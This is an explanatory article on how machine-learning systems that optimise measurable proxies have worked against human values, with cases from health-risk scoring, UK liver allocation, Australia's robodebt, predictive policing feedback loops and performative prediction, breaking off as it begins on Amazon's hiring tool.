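# How machine-learning systems have optimised proxies against human values: documented cases and what they share

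## Objectives, proxies and human values

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, police forces to decide where to patrol, employers to sort job applications, and social networks to pick what each user reads next. Each system works to raise or lower a number, which usually stands in for something a computer cannot count. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes companies that count clicks to learn what people like, school authorities that compare test scores to find good teachers, and cities that count arrests to measure crime. In medicine, spending on care has stood in for the need for care.

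A *value* is what the affected people or society would want a system to serve, such as health, fairness or an informed public. An *objective* is the quantity that engineers train or tune the system to raise or lower. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that they use in place of a value that is hard to measure. The same number can be a proxy and an objective. Clicks, for example, are a proxy for enjoyment, and they become an objective once engineers tune a news feed to get more of them. Substituting a proxy for a value often does little harm, but some systems have become very good at optimising a proxy while patients, applicants, readers or bystanders lost something they cared about.

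### How a learning system gets its aim

In a standard textbook definition of machine learning, which Thomas and Uminsky quote, a program learns from experience *E* at some class of tasks *T* if its performance, as measured by *P*, improves with that experience. *P* alone specifies the aim, and somebody has to choose it before learning starts.

A predictive model learns from records of past cases. Each record pairs what was known about a case with a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as an arrest, a hospital bill or a click. The model makes a guess for each record, and a *loss function* compares the guess with the label to produce a number, the *loss*, which is larger the worse the guess. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss across all the records. The designer of the loss function has to judge how much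 a false alarm matters relative to a missed case, and whether one large mistake is worse than many moderate ones.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores rather than from a list of right answers. It produces an output, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the *reward signal*, and it might be the points in a video game or a user's thumbs-up.

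After training, companies usually choose between several versions of a system by comparing them on a business metric such as page views, hours watched or quarterly earnings. A version that predicts its labels very well but lowers the business metric is unlikely to be released, so the metric also shapes the system's behaviour, even though it appears nowhere in the training code.

### A library that counts pages

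In an invented example, a town library lends e-books through an app and wants to recommend one book a fortnight to each reader. The librarians' value is that readers get books they are glad to have read. The library could find out only by asking each reader a month later, and most would not reply. But the app records every page turn, and people who give up on a book turn few pages, so the library uses the number of pages turned in the fortnight after a recommendation as its proxy.

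The data are two years of loans from a list that the librarians drew up by hand. The label for each loan is the number of pages turned. Write *xᵢ* for what the library knows about loan *i* (the reader's history, the book's subject and length), *yᵢ* for the pages turned, and *f* for the model with parameters *θ*. A common choice of loss over *n* loans is the average squared error:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

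If the model predicts 180 pages and the reader turns 200, that loan adds 400 to the sum. Because the errors are squared, one miss by 100 pages counts as much as a hundred misses by 10. Training lowers *J* and produces a predictor of page turns. A separate rule turns the predictor into a recommender by showing each reader the book with the highest prediction. The library then compares versions by average pages turned per recommendation.

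Suppose the catalogue holds four kinds of book. Readers read an average of 20 pages of books that don't suit them, and 10 in 100 are glad afterwards that they read them. They average 100 pages for short books of poems or essays and 200 for full-length novels and histories, and 70 in 100 are glad of each. They race through cliffhanger serials, averaging 400 pages, but only 30 in 100 are glad afterwards. Version 1 of the recommender only reorders the librarians' list, which has few serials on it. Version 2 draws on the whole catalogue and recommends serials to each reader until they run out.

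| Recommender | Unsuitable / short / full-length / serial, per 100 recommendations | Average pages turned | Readers glad, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians' list | 30 / 30 / 30 / 10 | 136 | 48 |
| Version 1 | 10 / 20 / 50 / 20 | 202 | 56 |
| Version 2 | 0 / 0 / 20 / 80 | 360 | 38 |

Version 1 improves both figures, mostly by weeding out unsuitable books, so an observer would conclude that page turns are a sound guide. Version 2 then raises the average by more than three quarters but leaves readers worse off than with no recommender. The predictions are accurate, the app follows them, and the library's only regular report shows its best fortnight ever.

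The relation between the two columns has also reversed. Readers who turned more pages were on average more likely to be glad under the librarians' list, but they are less likely to be glad in the records that version 2 generates.

### Goodhart's law

The library is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had kept a stable relation to it. Thomas and Uminsky report that in most countries that tried this, the relation broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",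 comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, though it is easy to mistake for a warning about spurious correlations. In the library, the correlation between page turns and satisfaction was real, but it depended on librarians choosing the books, and the recommender removed that condition.

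Most discussions of the law stress a different route, in which people change their behaviour because they know about the measure. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* describes researchers whose livelihood depends on countable output and who come to see quality in terms of what gets counted. Thomas and Uminsky retell an example from the 2000s, when the government set waiting-time targets for emergency departments in England's health service. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, made patients wait in ambulances queued outside, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but the figure in a survey of patients was 69 per cent.

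*Building less-flawed metrics* credits different people with identifying the two ways that metrics fail. The social scientist Donald Campbell saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart noticed that inferences about a system fail when its rules change. Both problems can occur in machine learning. In the library example, the recommender's selection is enough to spoil the measure, even though no reader cheats. Essay-grading software, by contrast, is open to cheating. At least 22 US states used programs that scored features such as sentence length and vocabulary, according to Thomas and Uminsky, and computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well.

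Thomas and Uminsky also argue that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, makes the problem more serious because the measure is the target by definition. This is a reason to expect trouble, but it does not show that trouble always follows. Version 1 of the library's recommender pursued the same target as version 2 and did some good. Later researchers have divided Goodhart's law into formal variants according to why the proxy and the goal diverge.

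### Why proxies are unavoidable

Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, explains why designers generally cannot use the value itself as the objective. Any decision that ranks options needs a single scale, so complex information has to be reduced to one magnitude. The information must also be available in time. Journal editors, for example, have to decide whether to accept a paper before they can know whether its finding will replicate. Resources are limited too, so an exam has a limited number of questions and a paper a limited number of reviewers. Machine learning adds a demand for volume, because a model may need labels for a million cases. Page counts can be collected automatically with each library loan, but a thoughtful interview with each reader would take extra work.

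People also disagree about some values. One librarian may care about pleasure, another about children's literacy, and a third about keeping local history in circulation. The standard example in research is fairness, which has many competing mathematical definitions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that reporting all of them does not solve the problem, because someone still has to select a metric, and justifying the selection takes conceptual work about what the value is.

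Any claim that a system worked against human values raises the question of whose values those are and who decides. Braganza concedes that a stated goal can be a mere public justification, and that defining it precisely is often very hard. But without naming a goal, no one can tell whether a proxy has drifted from it. Braganza offers a partial answer, which is that people can define a goal in part by pointing to where the proxy departs from it. Scientists may disagree about what good research is and still agree that a study nobody can replicate falls short. Similarly, in most of the documented failures of learning systems, people can establish that there was a loss without a complete account of health or of an informed public.

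### What counts as a case

The following sections document failures that meet three conditions. First, the system learned its behaviour from data. Second, it did well on its own objective, for example by making accurate predictions, earning a high reward or raising a business metric. Third, there is evidence from a source other than that objective of a loss in something people value. In the library example, that source would be a reader survey, which is also a proxy, but one that nobody has yet trained a system to improve.

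The second condition excludes malfunctions. If the library's model mispredicted page turns or the app crashed, the system would be failing by its own standard, and better engineering towards the same objective would help readers. In a proxy failure, such engineering can make things worse. Misuse is also excluded. When a fraudster uses a working text generator to write scam letters, the harm follows from the fraudster's purpose. The designers in a proxy failure usually meant well or only wanted to make money.

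Australia's robodebt scheme is a harder boundary case because it used hand-written rules. From 2015 the government used an automated process to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. The process relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed and on benefits, averaging assigned them A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. This could produce a debt they did not owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in 2023 that averaging as used was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and decided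 to reduce the debts based on averaging to zero.

Robodebt did not learn from data, although commentators often list it among the failures of artificial intelligence. The commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described "a system of business rules" and said that the rules stayed in place until people changed them. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* also separates systems that apply a fixed formula from those that use machine learning, but notes that both carry risks of bias, error and opacity. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* counts robodebt as an AI failure, and correctly identifies average income as a proxy for real income. The scheme did well by its own measure, identifying an estimated 734,000 overpayments, worth A$2 billion, by 2019.

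The distinction matters for diagnosis, though it made no difference to the people who received the letters. Somebody decided to divide annual income by the number of fortnights, and a lawyer could read that rule and object to it. At the library, the preference for serials arose without anyone writing a rule for it, from the label, the loan records and the instruction to show the top prediction, each of which looked reasonable on its own.

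### Kinds of evidence

A proxy failure looks like success on the operator's own figures, so the evidence for it has to come from other sources, which differ in what they can establish. The most direct is an audit with internal data. An auditor who has the library's predictions, its page counts and survey answers for the same readers can show how far the label departs from the value, and for which readers the gap is widest. An audit alone cannot show whether those readers would have fared better with another recommender.

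The library can measure the recommender's effect by assigning readers at random to version 2 or the librarians' list and surveying both groups a month later. Any difference beyond chance is an effect of the recommender. However, such experiments are usually short and cover only the people in them, so they would not detect authors who start writing serials because serials now get recommended.

A company's post-mortem on its own product can reveal details that outsiders rarely learn, including the exact objective, the metrics managers had when they approved the launch, and the warnings staff raised. But the company also decides what to leave out, so its account is more convincing when it embarrasses the company than when it excuses it.

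Courts and official inquiries can compel disclosure. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to its own tally, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Findings from such proceedings are strong on who knew what and whether anyone broke the law, but often weaker on how much of the harm came from the algorithm rather than the institution around it. A case that ends in a settlement may produce no findings. Few systems receive as much scrutiny as robodebt did. The commission recommended that where government services automate decisions, they make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could then examine a system without waiting for an inquiry.

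## Medical scores that predict the wrong outcome

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audits a score that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. The model accurately predicted the outcome it was trained to predict for both Black and White patients, but it still directed help away from Black patients who needed it. The researchers had the patients' medical records as well as the algorithm's inputs, objective and predictions, which outsiders rarely see together for a commercial system.

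### An accurate forecast of spending

Health systems use the score to help select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Places are scarce because they are expensive. Ideally, a health system would choose the patients whom the programme would help most, but that requires estimating how each person would fare with and without it. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict who those patients are, which is simpler. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

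The audit covered insured primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Each year the algorithm calculated a patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who decided whether the patient would benefit.

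The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did this well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

When the researchers compared the scores with health, they found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score. Using earlier clinical research, the team calculated that the gap in blood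 sugar control alone implied a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

Both findings can be true because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialist visits but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, drawn from earlier studies rather than from their audit: poorer patients struggle with transport, work and child care, and Black patients face discrimination and trust the health system less. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately must give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

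Statisticians call this *label bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest. Random errors in the label would largely cancel out over thousands of patients, but these ran in one direction for one group, so more data of the same kind would only have reproduced them more precisely.

To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it. They swapped the two whenever the White patient had fewer chronic conditions, continuing until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The result is an ideal, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.

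Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of risk scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made the share 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. If doctors had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions in each band, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

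### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method, leaving out race, and changing only the label. One model predicted total spending, a second predicted avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They tested each model on patients it had not been trained on. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

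| Label used in training | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the group. A developer comparing the models on predictive performance might still see them as nearly interchangeable, because each predicts the other two outcomes fairly well. The 26.7 per cent in the bottom row is a more realistic guide than 46.5 per cent to what a hospital could achieve with a working model.

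The research team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company repeated the analysis on national data for 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the existing data and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. (Chicago Booth's summary gives 86 per cent, but the paper's counts work out at 84.) The replication is strong evidence because it extended an audit of a single hospital to national data, and the company had little to gain from confirming the result.

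### Whether spending was the right target

An insurer could reply that the score was never meant to measure health. Insurers pay the bills, the programme exists partly to reduce them, and the most expensive patients offer the most room for savings. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, and the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms on how well they predicted cost. Convenience played a part too. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for its article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data are available in many datasets and need no cleaning.

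But total spending was a poor target even for an insurer who cared only about money. Care management saves money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Such an insurer should therefore want to find avoidable spending. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable spending captured about 15 per cent more of it than the model trained on total spending, and its high-risk group was 21.0 per cent Black rather than 14.1 per cent.

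The reply has some merit as an objection to using illness as the label. The model trained on chronic conditions captured slightly less avoidable spending than the total-spending model, so an insurer might have to give up some potential savings to reach sicker patients. Total spending is also the right label for forecasting next year's bills. The bias arises when a health system uses that forecast to ration nurses' time. None of the three labels measures what the programme would change for a particular patient, since some emergency visits would happen even with an attentive nurse.

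It is unclear how many health systems still rank patients by predicted spending. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include a better label in a future version. Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms based on race and ethnicity. A narrow reading of that request would have excluded the audited score, which did not use race.

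Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tested the same three kinds of label with a method that estimates how much data a model needs to learn each group's records. A gap in this amount between groups suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patient in each. In a sample of 1,024 patients, they found a clear gap between high-risk Black and White patients when the label was total cost, and no significant gap when it was chronic conditions. A developer could therefore run this check on a small sample before building the full model.

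### When extra information makes a score worse

Relabelling requires a better label, and developers do not always have one. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a developer stuck with a biased label can sometimes improve the model by removing variables. Developers commonly do the opposite and give the model every available variable, assuming that useless ones do no harm.

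Predicting spending more accurately can make a model worse at estimating need, as an invented example shows. A group of patients have identical diagnoses, but half live near a specialist clinic and half live far away. A patient's need is what their care would cost if nothing kept them from getting it. The nearby patients need $10,000 of care on average and receive it. The distant patients need $12,000, because people far from a clinic tend to be diagnosed only once they are quite ill, but they receive $6,000. A model that uses only diagnoses predicts spending of $8,000 for everyone. Adding distance changes the predictions to $10,000 and $6,000, which match each group's average spending exactly. But these predictions are worse estimates of need, and they rank the healthier half as needing more care.

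For the general result, let *Y* be the true outcome and *Y′* the proxy. A simple model predicts the proxy from a set of features *X*, and a fuller model also uses *Z*:

ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X]  and  ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]

The theorem gives the difference between their mean squared errors on the *true* outcome:

E[(ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(ŷ(X) − Y)²] = {E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]} − 2 E[Cov(ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

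The part in braces is the fuller model's improvement in predicting the proxy, and is never negative. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same *X*, the fuller model's predictions rise with the true outcome, and negative if they fall as it rises. The fuller model predicts the true outcome better only if twice the covariance exceeds the improvement on the proxy. In the clinic example, counting in thousands of dollars and ignoring variation within each half, the improvement on the proxy is 4 and the covariance is −2, so the error on need rises by 4 − 2(−2) = 8, from 10 to 18.

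A corollary covers a single feature *Z* that enters the prediction linearly. If *Z* changes the predictions at all, leaving it out reduces the error on the true outcome whenever

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

or when the covariance with the true outcome is zero. In words, a developer should drop a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes with more of the proxy but with less of the true outcome, or the other way round. Living near the clinic goes with more spending and less need, so it meets the condition. Where the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the conventional advice holds and extra information generally helps.

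In practice, a developer can compute the sign for the proxy from the data but usually cannot observe the sign for the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose main example is arrests as a proxy for crime, suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people or simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. For either method, the developer needs a theory of how the label came about.

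They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. They built two models to predict future medical costs. The fuller one used 150 predictors, including demographic details and past spending, and the simpler one used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model would have enrolled. The simpler model would have enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and also more Black patients. The comparison shows that a developer can reduce the harm from a bad label without replacing it, but not how much the commercial score would improve, because the fuller model used race and the commercial score did not.

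### The Transplant Benefit Score

A label can also mislead because it covers too short a period. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018 to offer livers to named patients across the country. The score is a statistical survival model, much simpler than most machine learning, but its weights come from the records of past patients. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, it uses 21 characteristics of the patient and seven of the donor.

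NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. A working group chose this measure in 2014 after looking for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which allocating livers by benefit reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life across the population.

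In practice the score counts survival over only five years, because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, argues that this underestimates the benefit for younger people. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 83 per cent of adults who have a planned first transplant are alive five years later. A 30-year-old who might live for decades with a new liver gets no credit for any year after the fifth.

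The patient groups cite a 2024 study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, who modelled the score using records from the Scottish transplant unit. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for patients aged 25 to 49, although the two groups had equally severe liver disease by standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same in both groups, at around 1,600 days out of a possible 1,826. Predicted survival without one was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Because the score counts only those 1,826 days, a patient predicted to live 861 days without a transplant can gain at most 965, however long they would live beyond that period, while a patient predicted to live 263 days can gain up to 1,563.

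*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, published in January 2026, compared survival over a longer period between patients who had transplants and patients who did not. The gain was 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69, and 3.67 from age 70. Over this period, the large advantage for older patients disappears, but the youngest adults do not gain the most. The groups were not randomised, so some of the difference may reflect which patients doctors selected. The waiting-list predictions may also be part of the problem, because the sickest patients often receive a transplant and the records seldom show how long they would have lived without one.

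Younger patients in the UK waited 156 days longer on average for a liver transplant than patients over 60, according to a BBC report relayed in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they become. That claim is too strong if it covers every route to a transplant. The UK's matching score governs livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria, but hospitals choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Those livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

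Waiting time alone cannot show whether the allocation is wrong, because a scheme meant to prevent deaths on the list should favour people who will die soon. The evidence on deaths is mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the annual figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, over a period that included the pandemic. The organisation also aimed to increase the years of life gained from donated livers, and a five-year cut-off is a poor measure of that. The patient groups would also consider quality of life, which the score omits. One patient who had a transplant at 27 described planning suicide after a couple of years on the list.

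NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score but apparently kept the same time horizon. Statisticians updated its underlying estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 the organisation stopped the score from depending on whether a patient was in hospital. It also made an adjustment for patients with liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) had called for more transparency about how the score works. A formal review presented draft recommendations in September 2025, and PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, agreed that the scheme needed to change. Late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating and implementing the changes.

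## Policing, welfare and hiring models trained on past decisions

Arrests, findings of fraud and job offers are decisions by the same institutions that later use the models, whereas a medical bill depends on many people's choices, including the patient's. A model trained on arrests therefore reflects where officers patrolled as well as where people committed crimes. As Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out, it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record in a heavily policed neighbourhood, so two people with identical records may have behaved differently.

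The institution then uses the model's output to choose whom to stop, investigate or hire next, and those choices determine which new records it collects. For example, an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. If engineers retrain the model on the new records, they create a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. The loop can hide the original error, because the new records come mostly from people and places the model already rated highly.

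### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with one police officer, two districts and an urn. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the district it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added. Over time the officer visits each district roughly in proportion to its recorded crime.

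Suppose true crime is equal in the two districts, so the officer finds a crime on one visit in five in either, but old records list 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. In the first 100 days the officer visits A about 60 times and finds 12 crimes, and visits B about 40 times and finds 8. The records now show 72 and 48, still a ratio of 60 to 40. The table continues the example with average figures. Its last two columns show what happens if the police instead send the officer every day to the district with more records.

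| Day | Proportional patrols: records in A and B | A's share | All patrols to the top district: records in A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 72 and 48 | 60% | 80 and 40 | 67% |
| 200 | 84 and 56 | 60% | 100 and 40 | 71% |
| 300 | 96 and 64 | 60% | 120 and 40 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 180 and 120 | 60% | 260 and 40 | 87% |

With proportional patrols, an analyst can never learn from the records that the districts are alike, and after 1,000 days will find three times as much evidence for the original error. In any single run, A's share fluctuates before settling at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting records. If A starts with 60 records and the other district with 40, A's share usually settles between about 50 and 70 per cent. If each district starts with a single record, every final split is equally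 likely.

Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime also concentrates them in one district when true crime rates differ. If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second district eventually receives all the patrols. This can be very slow. Starting from 50 records each, the model's average path takes more than a million visits before the second district holds two-thirds of the records. The shift is faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug use and letting old records gradually expire. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 days the urn model was sending it all of them.

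Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the police are. Giving these reports the same weight as officers' discoveries reduces the error but does not remove it. Under the researchers' formula, the busier district's long-run share is then about 60 per cent.

Their remedy is to discard a share of each district's new crime records equal to its share of patrols. If 60 per cent of patrols go to A, the police discard 60 per cent of the crimes that officers discover there and 40 per cent of those they discover in B. In the example, this leaves 4.8 of A's 12 new crimes and 4.8 of B's 8, so the old imbalance gradually fades. A police force could do this without access to the software's inner workings. But the method assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in both districts. If they search people more readily in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

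### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (2016), in which Lum and Isaac ran a commercial algorithm on the city's police records. The company PredPol had published the algorithm, which adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes and uses no personal information.

To check the police records, the researchers estimated drug use without using police data. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

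Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm forecast drug crime for every square of a city grid on every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in each group. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those crimes back into the data. The forecasts for the targeted squares exceeded those for other squares by a growing margin.

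No officer in Oakland followed these forecasts, and the 20 per cent is an assumption. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. Critics doubted whether people use drugs near where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers reply that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing, and that the feedback result would hold even if their map of drug use were wrong. They are right about the feedback result because it follows from the assumed extra discoveries, but for the same reason it cannot show how strong the loop would be in a real city.

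Later work suggests that the loop does not always strengthen the same bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Racial disparities grew in most scenarios. In the others, recorded crime shifted between neighbourhoods during the simulation, and by the end a different racial group was receiving the most police attention.

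Governments are still expanding this kind of policing. Alex Murray, the national lead for artificial intelligence at Britain's National Crime Agency, accepted that predictive policing may involve bias, Arab48 (2026) reports. He promised that a new £115 million national centre would assess products for police forces, which currently each decide for themselves. In the United States, Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and help local police choose which drivers to pull over, even though the drivers are not suspected of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026). If such units learn from what police find when they search these drivers, they will have no data on drivers who were not stopped.

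### When a forecast changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the records but leave crime itself alone. Some forecasts also change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general framework that covers both. Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution *D*. In performative prediction they come from *D(θ)*, which depends on the parameters *θ* of the model in use. A model with parameters *θ*ₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss ℓ on the data that its own use produces:

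θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to applicants with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. The following invented numbers illustrate their formulas for a simple case. Two equally large groups of borrowers would default at rates of 60 and 40 per cent if the bank's forecasts had no effect. For each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50, the bank's pricing raises or lowers that group's default rate by 0.3 points.

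The bank first forecasts 60 and 40 per cent for the two groups, and observes 63 and 37. It retrains on those figures and observes 63.9 and 36.1. After a few more rounds, the figures settle at about 64.3 and 35.7, where the forecasts match the outcomes and retraining changes nothing. The bank's own pricing has widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to almost 29. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model.

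A stable point may not be the best one even by the bank's own measure, average squared error. The model with the lowest error, once its effects on borrowers are counted, forecasts default rates of 75 and 25 per cent for the two groups and produces rates of 67.5 and 32.5 per cent. Its forecasts are wrong, but its error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 at the stable point, because it pushes the two groups towards more predictable outcomes. The riskier group would be even worse off than at the stable point.

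Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the restriction on how the data respond if the institution can choose at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) continues the work on stable mixtures of models. These results make equilibrium easier to reach, but that does not help borrowers if the equilibrium resembles the bank's.

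The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. The bank example shows one difference, since acting on the score makes it a more accurate forecast rather than a less useful one.

### Amazon's hiring tool

A model can also reproduce past patterns without a feedback loop. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. The team trained 500 models for particular jobs and locations on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms.

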